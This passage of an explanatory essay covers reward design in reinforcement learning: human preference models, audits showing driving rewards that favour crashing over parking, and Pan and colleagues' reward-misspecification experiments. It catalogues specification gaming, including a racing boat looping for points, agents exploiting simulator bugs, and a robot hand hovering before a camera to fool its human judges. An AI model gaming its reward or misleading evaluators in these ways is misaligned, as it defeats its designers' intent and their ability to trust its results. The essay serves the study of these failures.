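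To test the models on real choices, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid of a hundred squares. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. Each participant played the game, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

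They measured how well each model predicted these choices using cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model did better at 0.57, but neither came close to fully accounting for people's choices. A model would score 0.57 by giving the chosen segment a probability of about 57% every time, and 0.62 by giving it about 54%. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people could also answer that two segments were equally good, and no model can score below 0.69 on such an answer.

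A further test supports the idea that people consider where a segment leads. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more. When the researchers divided the data into small sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always did. The researchers had collected extra segment pairs to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, it produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

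People thus seem to look further ahead when they compare behaviour than the feedback from Ho and colleagues' dog trainers might suggest. The two findings are compatible, because a person who praises a correct step is also judging where it leads. Both kinds of judgement already take the future into account, so problems arise when an agent adds them up as if each were a reward for the present step alone.

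### When a judgement becomes a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* analyses that case. The *optimal advantage* of an action is its return minus the return of the best action in the same state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' optimal advantages. If people choose by regret but the program models them as choosing by partial return, it will learn estimates of optimal advantages and output them as rewards.

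This would do no harm if the estimates were perfect. The true value of each state is the ideal potential for potential-based shaping, and shaping with it turns the original reward into the optimal advantage, so the best policies stay the same. The discount factor also stops mattering, because an agent that always takes the best action gets zero at every step.

Real estimates contain errors, and an agent that sums rewards can collect the same error repeatedly. For the robot that loses 1 per step, a step towards the dock has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the program learns +1.5 and −0.5 instead. Both numbers are too high by 1.5, and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect this error. A step forward and a step back now add up to +1, so with γ = 1 and no time limit the robot will pace back and forth for ever. Errors in only a few states can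 also cause such behaviour, because it depends on the loop with the highest total.

The earlier remedy of treating a finished episode as continuing at zero reward helps to fix the constant. A simpler remedy is to stop adding up the learned numbers and have the agent take the action with the highest number in each state. It then compares 1.5 with −0.5 and walks to the dock. Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents used human praise in this way, and the method works here for the same reason. The drawback is also similar, since an agent that has learned only which actions are best in one environment may have little to guide it when the environment changes.

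### Changing the model or the people

The regret model also makes a questionable assumption, that people judge the decision rather than the outcome when chance affects the result. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 50. Buying it loses 0.5 on average, so a segment in which someone buys a ticket has a regret of 0.5, even if the ticket wins. A person who sees the ticket win may well prefer that segment to one in which nobody buys a ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the experimenter asks.

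*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, therefore distinguishes regret from the *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus V(end) minus V(start). In a deterministic task, this change is the negative of the regret. For the winning ticket it is 49, because it includes the actual outcome.

Both measures assume that the person knows how the environment works and expects the agent to act optimally after the segment ends. The *bootstrapped return* model, which Marklund and Van Roy introduced in 2024, drops these assumptions. It adds the partial return to the person's own estimate of the return after the segment ends. Suppose the robot ends segment A three steps from the dock, but the person wrongly believes that a door on the way is locked and that the detour takes nine steps. The bootstrapped return is −2 − 9 = −11,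 but for someone who knew the door was open it would be −2 − 3 = −5. If the person rejects A, a program that uses the correct value of −3 may infer that the person dislikes something about that part of the room. Under the bootstrapped model, the person may instead want the same thing as everyone else and be mistaken about the door.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly took the opposite approach and tried to make people's choices fit a chosen model. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret while people were choosing, and people's choices followed that measure quite closely. People can evidently use a sum when somebody calculates it for them, but nobody could display it in real training, because calculating it requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

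In another experiment, the researchers taught people to judge segments by one of the two measures, without displaying any values during the choices. This also worked well in the task where people had learned the method. When people in a follow-up had to apply what they had learned to a new task, the training for one of the models had no effect on their choices, possibly because the procedure had tired them out. The simplest intervention, changing only the wording of the question, moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

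## Audits and surveys of reward functions in use

The Hungry Thirsty study leaves open whether researchers do better when they design rewards for their own projects. Knox and colleagues looked at published work on autonomous driving, where a learned policy controls a car, usually in a simulator. They collected 19 papers, made up of every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began and some from respected venues that focus on driving. They picked ten of these for closer study and describe the choice as arbitrary.

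Only one of those ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end an episode. A reader needs all four to work out what an agent gains from a given behaviour. The researchers got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the authors.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues judged the reward functions with eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first five indicates a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

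| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trajectory has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving has a higher expected return than parking at crash rates people would reject | 9 of 9 |
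| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | One subtle case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until agents behaved acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

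The shaping terms reward the habits of good drivers, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or staying in one lane, but each habit is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Steering straight, unlike saving fuel, has no value in itself that could offset a worse drive.

Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, two acknowledged it. Only one, about a racing game, discussed a drawback of its shaping, which kept the car in the centre of the track instead of on the best line. Five of the eight did not report returns, so readers cannot tell whether bad driving came from the reward function or from a learner that failed to maximise it. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, but they suspect that designers had removed any before publication.

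The finding about missing outcomes is more subjective. The researchers listed eight outcomes that matter in a drive, including progress, collisions, passenger experience and wear on the vehicle, and judged that every reward function omitted at least one.

Including an outcome in a reward function does not guarantee that the rewards for it add up sensibly, as the researchers found when they tried to write a progress term themselves. They rewarded the car at each step with the fraction of the route it covered, for a total of 1 over a complete trip. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the second service.

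### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues checked the order of preference with the comparison described earlier, between a car that stays parked and one that crashes, here halfway through a drive. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision seemed impossible in the tenth task. They added the rewards without discounting and assumed that the car avoided unnecessary penalties before the crash. If a paper gave too little information about trip length, they used 1 km.

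Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine, including the two that correctly gave staying parked the higher return.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
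| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the pedestrian task, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed. Their later figures for the same task match −2,342.)

The city-driving reward function comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained in speed. It subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that ends up entirely in the wrong lane and is totally damaged in a crash after 500 metres at 60 km/h gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. The damage penalty equals the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres. In the roundabout task, the collision penalty is 10, which the car earns back in about a fifth of a second at the best speed.

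Discounting does not fix the CARLA function. Its first author thought the team had used γ = 0.99. At that value, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a steady speed of 60 km/h, crashing halfway is worth about 160, completing the trip about 170, and staying parked 0. Crashing is worth nearly as much as completing the trip because the crash comes thirty seconds after the start, when the remaining rewards are discounted to a small fraction of their value.

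Despite the wrong order, a policy that can avoid a crash earns more by doing so, because a collision in CARLA ends the episode. A car that crashes halfway gives up about 500 in further progress. This lost reward is the main deterrent, but it shrinks as the car approaches its destination. Ten metres from the end, the car has only about 10 left to lose, plus any penalty for leaving its lane.

Even the two functions that gave the right order depend on the time limit. In the pedestrian task, a stationary car loses 1 per second, and the researchers stopped counting after 120 seconds. A car that waited 39 minutes would lose as much as one that crashed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for a car stuck behind an obstacle, where driving into the obstacle may eventually give a higher return than waiting.

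### How much risk is worth taking

A real driver chooses between staying at home and making a trip that will probably go well. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an *indifference point* for each reward function, the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Then

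0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 50/60 = 5/6.

At this point the car completes five trips for every crash. To express the result as a distance, the researchers used

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length,

where the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With 10 km trips, this gives 5.5 × 10 = 55 km. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked for any car that averages more than 55 km between crashes.

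Under seven of the nine published reward functions, driving has a higher return than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash. Under the other two, driving has a higher return only if the car travels far enough between crashes, about 0.11 km in the junction task and 1.02 km in the pedestrian task. For comparison, the researchers estimated that American 16- and 17-year-olds driving over the legal alcohol limit crash about once every 2,000 km, so even the strictest function favours driving over staying parked at a crash rate roughly 2,000 times theirs.

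The exact ratio should not be taken too seriously. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and the racing game was never meant to meet real safety standards. Trip length also matters a great deal, and trips in the pedestrian task are only about 40 metres long. But even if we apply that task's ratio of about 25 successful trips per crash to 10 km trips, the break-even distance is only about 256 km.

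To reach 2,000 km in the worked example, the designer would have to lower the return from a crash from −50 to about −1,995.

### Would a heavy crash penalty stop the car from moving?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. In the worked example, a beginner agent that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of −20, so it does better by staying parked, which teaches it nothing about driving. With a crash return of −1,995, driving would be worthwhile only once the agent crashed on fewer than about one trip in 200.

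*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. The designers first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative, so they replaced the reward with one that encourages high speed.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use temporary shaping. Designers would first write a true reward function with an acceptable tolerance of risk and keep it fixed. During training, the crash penalty would start small and rise to its true value as the car improved, so the agent would finish training on the true reward. With a crash return of −5, for instance, the beginner would average 2.5 per trip and have an incentive to practise. The plan is sensible, but the researchers did not test it and list a demonstration as future work.

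*Shape Your Body* (2026) trains walking robots with a reward function that has 23 terms. The function multiplies most of the penalties by a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1, so they can be weak early in training. It also raises any negative subtotal to zero before adding a small bonus for staying alive, which removes the incentive to end an episode early.

Designers can also forbid the worst actions outright. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) argues that designers of medical agents should not rely on large negative rewards alone to enforce hard clinical limits, because the agent can accept a penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

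### What designers report doing

Comparing the returns for the crash and the parked car takes only a few multiplications. Seven of the nine reward functions rank the two in the wrong order, which suggests that most teams never made the comparison, but the returns alone can't confirm this. Some designers may have known that the penalty was too low and accepted it to keep the car moving. Others may have relied on the end of the episode as the real punishment, or copied the numbers from an earlier project. Knox and colleagues asked authors about their design process but do not report asking whether anyone had calculated a return.

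All eight teams that described their process started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept this tuning only when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. Otherwise the designer is changing the problem to suit the learner, which can overfit the reward function to one algorithm.

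Reward designers also use trial and error outside driving. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent one. Half had been working on robots, and others on grid worlds, games or tasks with several agents.

The survey also asked how people had judged their reward functions during this process, and respondents could choose several answers. Eighteen had watched the agent after training, and fifteen had plotted some measure of performance. Six had plotted the return under the reward function they were changing. Only two had scored example trajectories, the option closest to comparing a crash with a parked car. The sample is small and respondents answered from memory, but the results support the suspicion that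 designers seldom compare returns before training.

Watching trained agents catches some faults. Seven respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward function to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, so respondents often used trial and error to speed up learning as well as to correct the task. Fifteen had started from a reward function that someone else had written, so a fault in a published function could spread.

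### Has practice changed?

No later audit appears to have repeated these return calculations on other papers, so we don't know whether the proportion would still be seven out of nine. Reviews and individual papers since 2024 suggest that hand-tuned sums are still normal, although some newer reward functions pass the crash test.

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed papers on reward functions for driving and found that most simply added their reward terms together. Nine papers left out comfort, and some progress terms could reward a car for driving away from its destination. The review includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues had studied closely, so it is not independent evidence of a trend. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating reward functions apart from the eight sanity checks, and they consider it impractical to look for every unwanted incentive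 by hand. That is a fair objection to searching for loopholes, but comparing two chosen trajectories is easy, and Muslimani and colleagues have since automated part of that comparison.

Abouelazm and colleagues suggest a larger change, which is to stop adding the terms together and use a *rulebook* instead. A rulebook lists rules in order of priority, and a trajectory is judged by the rules it breaks. The designer no longer has to tune weights, but still has to decide which rules matter most.

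Shaping also remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists deviation from the lane centre, collision penalties and speed control among the most frequent reward terms.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a much simpler reward function: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A car that crashes and never arrives gets −0.75, correctly less than the 0 it would get for staying parked. But the indifference point is a 3/7 chance of reaching the goal, so even a car that crashes on just under four trips in seven has a higher expected return from driving than from parking. The episode also continues after a collision, so a car that crashes once and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, more than a parked one.

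In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated driver its own collision penalty, which grows with speed. The harshest possible penalty at 10 metres per second is 2, and each waypoint on the route earns 0.25, so a driver that passes nine waypoints before such a crash can still finish with a higher total reward than a parked car. The low penalties are partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted a varied population of drivers. An auditor who looked only at the total rewards could mistake this choice for an oversight.

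In robotics, *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual reward function as a weighted sum and says that designers have no systematic way to set the weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which studies simulated human arms, says that the prevailing approach is unstructured trial and error, but it found that a wide range of weights produced good movements. In a task where the arm had to follow a moving target, smaller bonuses worked better. The researchers suspect this was because the arm could collect the bonus many times in a trial, adding to its total reward each time.

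Reward design is harder in medicine because researchers usually learn from old records and cannot safely try out a policy on patients. *medR* (2026) says that the choice of reward weights in this field is largely ad hoc and that there are no guidelines for designing effective clinical rewards. Zhao recommends varying the reward definition to see how the learned policy changes, and treating large differences as a sign that the researchers have not yet specified the problem properly.

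*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* uses step rewards that cannot outweigh the outcome, at least without discounting. The agent gets +50 if the patient survives and −50 if the patient dies. At each step, it loses 0.3 for every point the patient's organ-failure score rises and gains 0.3 for every point the score falls. Rises and falls cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the step rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the first and last scores. The score ranges from 0 to 24, so their total is at most 7.2 in either direction, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 100.

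That study used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. But the agent acts every two hours, so a death one week away is 84 steps in the future and keeps only 43% of its weight.

Adding up rewards is more natural in finance, because the profits from each period add up to the total profit. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) describes rewards based on profit, on investors' utility and on the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return above a safe rate by its variability. A sum of ratios is harder to interpret, since adding up the Sharpe ratios calculated at each step does not give the Sharpe ratio for the whole period. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) warns that relying on any single measure can lead to reward hacking and combines four instead, which requires the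 designer to decide how much each one counts.

Knox and colleagues suggest that designers of driving agents could avoid arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would carry a penalty of $11.60.

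## Recorded cases and experiments with trained agents

The audits compared returns on paper, but an agent in training may never find the behaviour with the highest return. Researchers have reported odd behaviour in trained agents for almost thirty years, and a few reports give enough detail to check that behaviour against the sum of rewards.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

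Suppose the bicycle earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half and 60 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns 60 points for about 188 metres of riding. Riding straight to the goal earns points about three times as fast, but the total stops at 1,000 when the bicycle arrives. Circling reaches that total after about 3.1 kilometres and keeps earning points.

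Heavier discounting could reverse this result, so that the bicycle would earn more by riding to the goal than by circling. Let w be the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps after 1,000 metres of riding. If riding towards a goal forever would be worth 1, the straight ride is worth 1 − w and circling is worth about 1/π, or 0.32. Circling is therefore better only if w is above about 0.68, and a reward for arriving would raise that threshold.

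Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that a bicycle is very stable on a circle of a certain size. The circles earned reward, but an agent that still fell over a lot could have settled on them for their stability, even if riding straight had the higher return. An equal penalty for riding away from the goal would have removed the gain from each lap, as it does for the pacing robot.

A robot footballer's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand at the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* debunks a famous story about machine learning and lists this case among the real failures that people could cite instead.

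### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent trained to score highly would still finish the race.

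The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

A boat that follows the course reaches a limited number of targets before the race ends, so its total reward is capped. In the lagoon, the total grows for as long as the agent can keep circling. Anyone could have predicted this, but only after noticing that the targets reappear and how quickly. A finishing bonus worth a quarter of the average human score would have made a normal race better than the loop. The boat might then have circled until the last moment before finishing, as the pacing robot did.

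Most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study graded moments one by one, but the OpenAI researchers reused a score designed for people. Nearly all people want to finish a race whatever the scoring rules, so OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players. It also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That is possible, but feedback can also create loops, as it did for most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's maze.

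Other game scores have the same weakness. In Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy repeatedly. In Road Runner, agents learned to die at a precise moment near the end of the first level, because replaying part of that level earned more points than playing the second. One team trained a second network on human judgements to block the fatal moves. The death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but deaths did not stop, because the agent could stumble on ways of dying that the blocking network did not recognise.

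### An arm that would not let go

In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a brick and stack it on another. One of their reward functions gave 0.25 when the arm had grasped the brick and 1.0 when it had completed the stack. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes their list of failures from the design process. In one, the agent did not stack the brick because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

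Whether the reward function was at fault depends on how long the stacking reward lasts. Suppose the grasping reward arrives at every step and γ = 0.99, so that holding the brick forever is worth 25. If stacking earns 1.0 once and ends the episode, holding is worth far more, and better learning would not lead the agent to stack. If the 1.0 arrives at every step after stacking, a finished stack is worth 100. Stacking is then better as long as letting go leaves the arm without reward for fewer than about 138 steps, and an agent that keeps holding has failed to learn. Popov and colleagues' explanation fits both versions. Of the reward functions they tested, only one that also included smoothly varying rewards based on distance made the full task learnable.

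Agents also learn to end episodes early to avoid negative rewards. The software engineer Alex Irpan relayed a colleague's account of an agent learning to navigate a room, though he had seen no video of it. The episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common inside the room and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and receive a total reward of 0. This is the same problem as in the example of the robot and the pit.

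### Faults that a sum would not reveal

The arm in Popov and colleagues' project also learned to flip a red brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick stands on the blue one and, if the bricks are the same size, also when the red brick lies upside down on the table.

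The designers could have added up the rewards for stacking, dropping and holding the brick and found nothing wrong. They would have had to think of the flip to notice the problem, and then it would have been obvious without adding anything up. Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring the outcome better, by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the two bricks to line up.

Further cases from the two collections divide in the same way. A designer could have predicted the first three in the table by adding up rewards, but the other four depended on a detail of the sensors or the simulator.

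| Agent | Reward | Learned behaviour | What the designer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter-passing robot | Being close to the goal | Came close but avoided the goal | Steps spent near the goal add up |
| Pancake-cooking arm | Each step with the pancake off the floor | Threw the pancake as hard as it could | A long flight lasts many steps |
| Pokémon player | Penalty for losing a battle | Stopped pressing "continue" after a loss | A penalty postponed forever costs nothing |
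| Robot vacuum cleaner | Speed, with a penalty for hitting the bumper | Drove backwards | The back has no bumper |
| Arm reaching for a point above a table | Reaching the point | Knocked the table over, so that the point landed beside the arm | The point moved with the table |
| Simulated walker | Walking | Hooked its legs together and slid | The simulated physics allowed it |
| Block-stacking agent | Keeping a wall sensor pressed | Pressed the sensor so precisely that it stayed on without contact | The sensor had a bug |

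An agent playing Q\*bert showed both kinds of failure. It learned to jump to its death so that an enemy would follow, which earned points steadily. A designer who knew the rules could have calculated that this would be rewarded. The agent also found a sequence of jumps that sometimes made the whole level flash and the score rise rapidly until somebody reset the game. Apparently nobody had known about this bug, so no designer could have accounted for it.

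Considering total reward therefore helps when the designer understands the task but has chosen numbers that favour the wrong behaviour. It helps little when the reward measures the wrong thing or the environment works differently from how the designer thinks. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such mistaken assumptions are also a problem outside simulators, because they often concern details the designer never considered. Their example is a traffic system whose designers forget that the routing software may have security holes.

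A learned reward can have the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. Adding up their judgements more carefully would not have helped, because the judgements were wrong at every step.

### More capable agents and the same faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether failures become more or less likely as agents improve, which individual cases do not show. They deliberately wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents on the true reward.

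The experiments used four simulated tasks. In the first, an agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, modelled on data from Austin, Texas. The third is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. In the fourth, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

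Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and some measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
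| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards surviving without shooting | No | No |
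| Insulin | Considers health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the five cases where the true reward fell, larger networks generally did better on the proxy and worse on the task. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, and the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

The clearest example comes from a task in which cars join a motorway from a side road, where the proxy reward used average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks slowed the motorway traffic a little and let the cars merge. Larger networks kept the merging cars stopped on the side road so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down.

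An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose there are twenty cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays put, the twenty travel at 25 and the average is 20 × 25/21 = 23.8, so the proxy is higher at every step. Over a two-kilometre trip, the twenty cars also save 20 seconds each, or 400 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has been stuck for about 400 seconds longer than its own trip would have taken, its delay cancels that saving, and the average commute keeps getting worse from then on. The average speed doesn't reflect the growing delay, because a stationary car lowers it by the same amount at each step, however long it has waited.

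A designer could have found this fault on paper by comparing the proxy returns of the two trajectories. Blocking the side road had the higher return regardless of network size, but the small networks had failed to find it.

The epidemic result is harder to judge. With a proxy that ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it includes political cost, since people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of infection. Many public-health officials would probably prefer the larger networks' policy. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the weight given to political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a version of the task in which political cost has the same coefficient as infections.

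Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, with weaker results. When the cars could choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More virus testing, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward only slightly. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training on that proxy raised both rewards at first but eventually lowered the true reward.

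More capability also helped in one case, the other Riverraid task. Its proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without doing anything. Adding up rewards would have shown that staying still earned a high proxy reward, but not that the simulator allowed it.

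In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation on ordinary behaviour would have seen little reason to worry. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate quality and flagging large differences.

### Later work on the same tasks

Several later papers reuse these simulations, mostly to test remedies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks to compare agents trained on a proxy with an ordinary base policy, such as cars that drive roughly as people do. The proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy in every task, but the correlation broke down when agents were trained on the proxy, and those agents did worse on the true reward than the base policy.

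The traffic task shows how the correlation can break down. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, and cars almost never wait on a side road indefinitely. The designer's evidence for the proxy therefore comes from driving unlike the trained agent's.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the agent moves away from the base policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, based on how differently the two policies choose actions. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on how differently the policies distribute their time over states and actions, because small differences in actions can lead to very different states. For example, a car that brakes slightly more than usual at every step may end up stationary. Training with their penalty achieved higher true reward than training without a penalty in all the tasks,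 while the action-based penalty was hard to tune in some. They also proved that, with a suitable penalty, the penalized proxy reward gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy is more strongly correlated with the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same environments and again describes self-driving cars that block the side road under the proxy. Its base policy for the epidemic imitates a mix of strategies governments used during the pandemic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains agents to cope with a range of possible true rewards that correlate with the proxy. In its traffic task, the proxy and the true reward share two of their three terms, with identical weights. The third term is speed in the proxy and commuting time in the true reward.

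These papers show that the failures are reproducible enough to serve as a benchmark, but the papers focus on remedies rather than on whether more capable agents fail more often. Descriptions of the insulin task also differ. Pan and colleagues describe a proxy that measures health risk and leaves out the cost of treatment, whereas in the 2025 and 2026 papers, cost is the proxy and health risk is the true reward.

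### How common are these failures?

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, from earlier lists and from researchers' submissions. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, limits the term to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not merely a poor solution. This rule is sensible for a list of examples, but it leaves out minor failures, such as an agent that is slightly too cautious. The list also has no count of projects in which agents behaved as intended, so it cannot show how often reward functions fail.

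The same applies to Pan and colleagues' experiments. Five of their nine proxies lowered the true reward, but they designed all nine to be faulty, so we cannot infer from that proportion how often reward functions fail when designers are trying to get them right.

Anecdotes also change as people retell them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces how a story was told over decades about a network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, and concludes that it probably never happened. The essay also wrongly says that Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled the goal, when they reported circles around the starting point. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward, which suggests that the researchers added them to guide learning, but the researchers used the game's score unchanged. Neither error affects whether the agent exploited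 its reward, but the second misleads readers about how the designers went wrong.

Other failures never reach a collection because designers fix them first. Randløv and Alstrøm could easily have published only their final reward function, and Popov and colleagues covered three failures in a single sentence. Knox and colleagues suspected that the driving papers they audited also left out failures that had been fixed. The closest figure to a rate in this literature comes from Booth and colleagues' survey, in which seven of 24 practitioners had closed a loophole. The group is small, and the figure counts only loopholes that somebody noticed.

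## Step rewards and final rewards in training language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model is the agent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit.

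An episode lasts much longer when the model works as an agent. The model might search the web, read a page, run a program and search again before it answers. Each exchange with a tool is a *turn*, and some tasks take tens or hundreds of turns.

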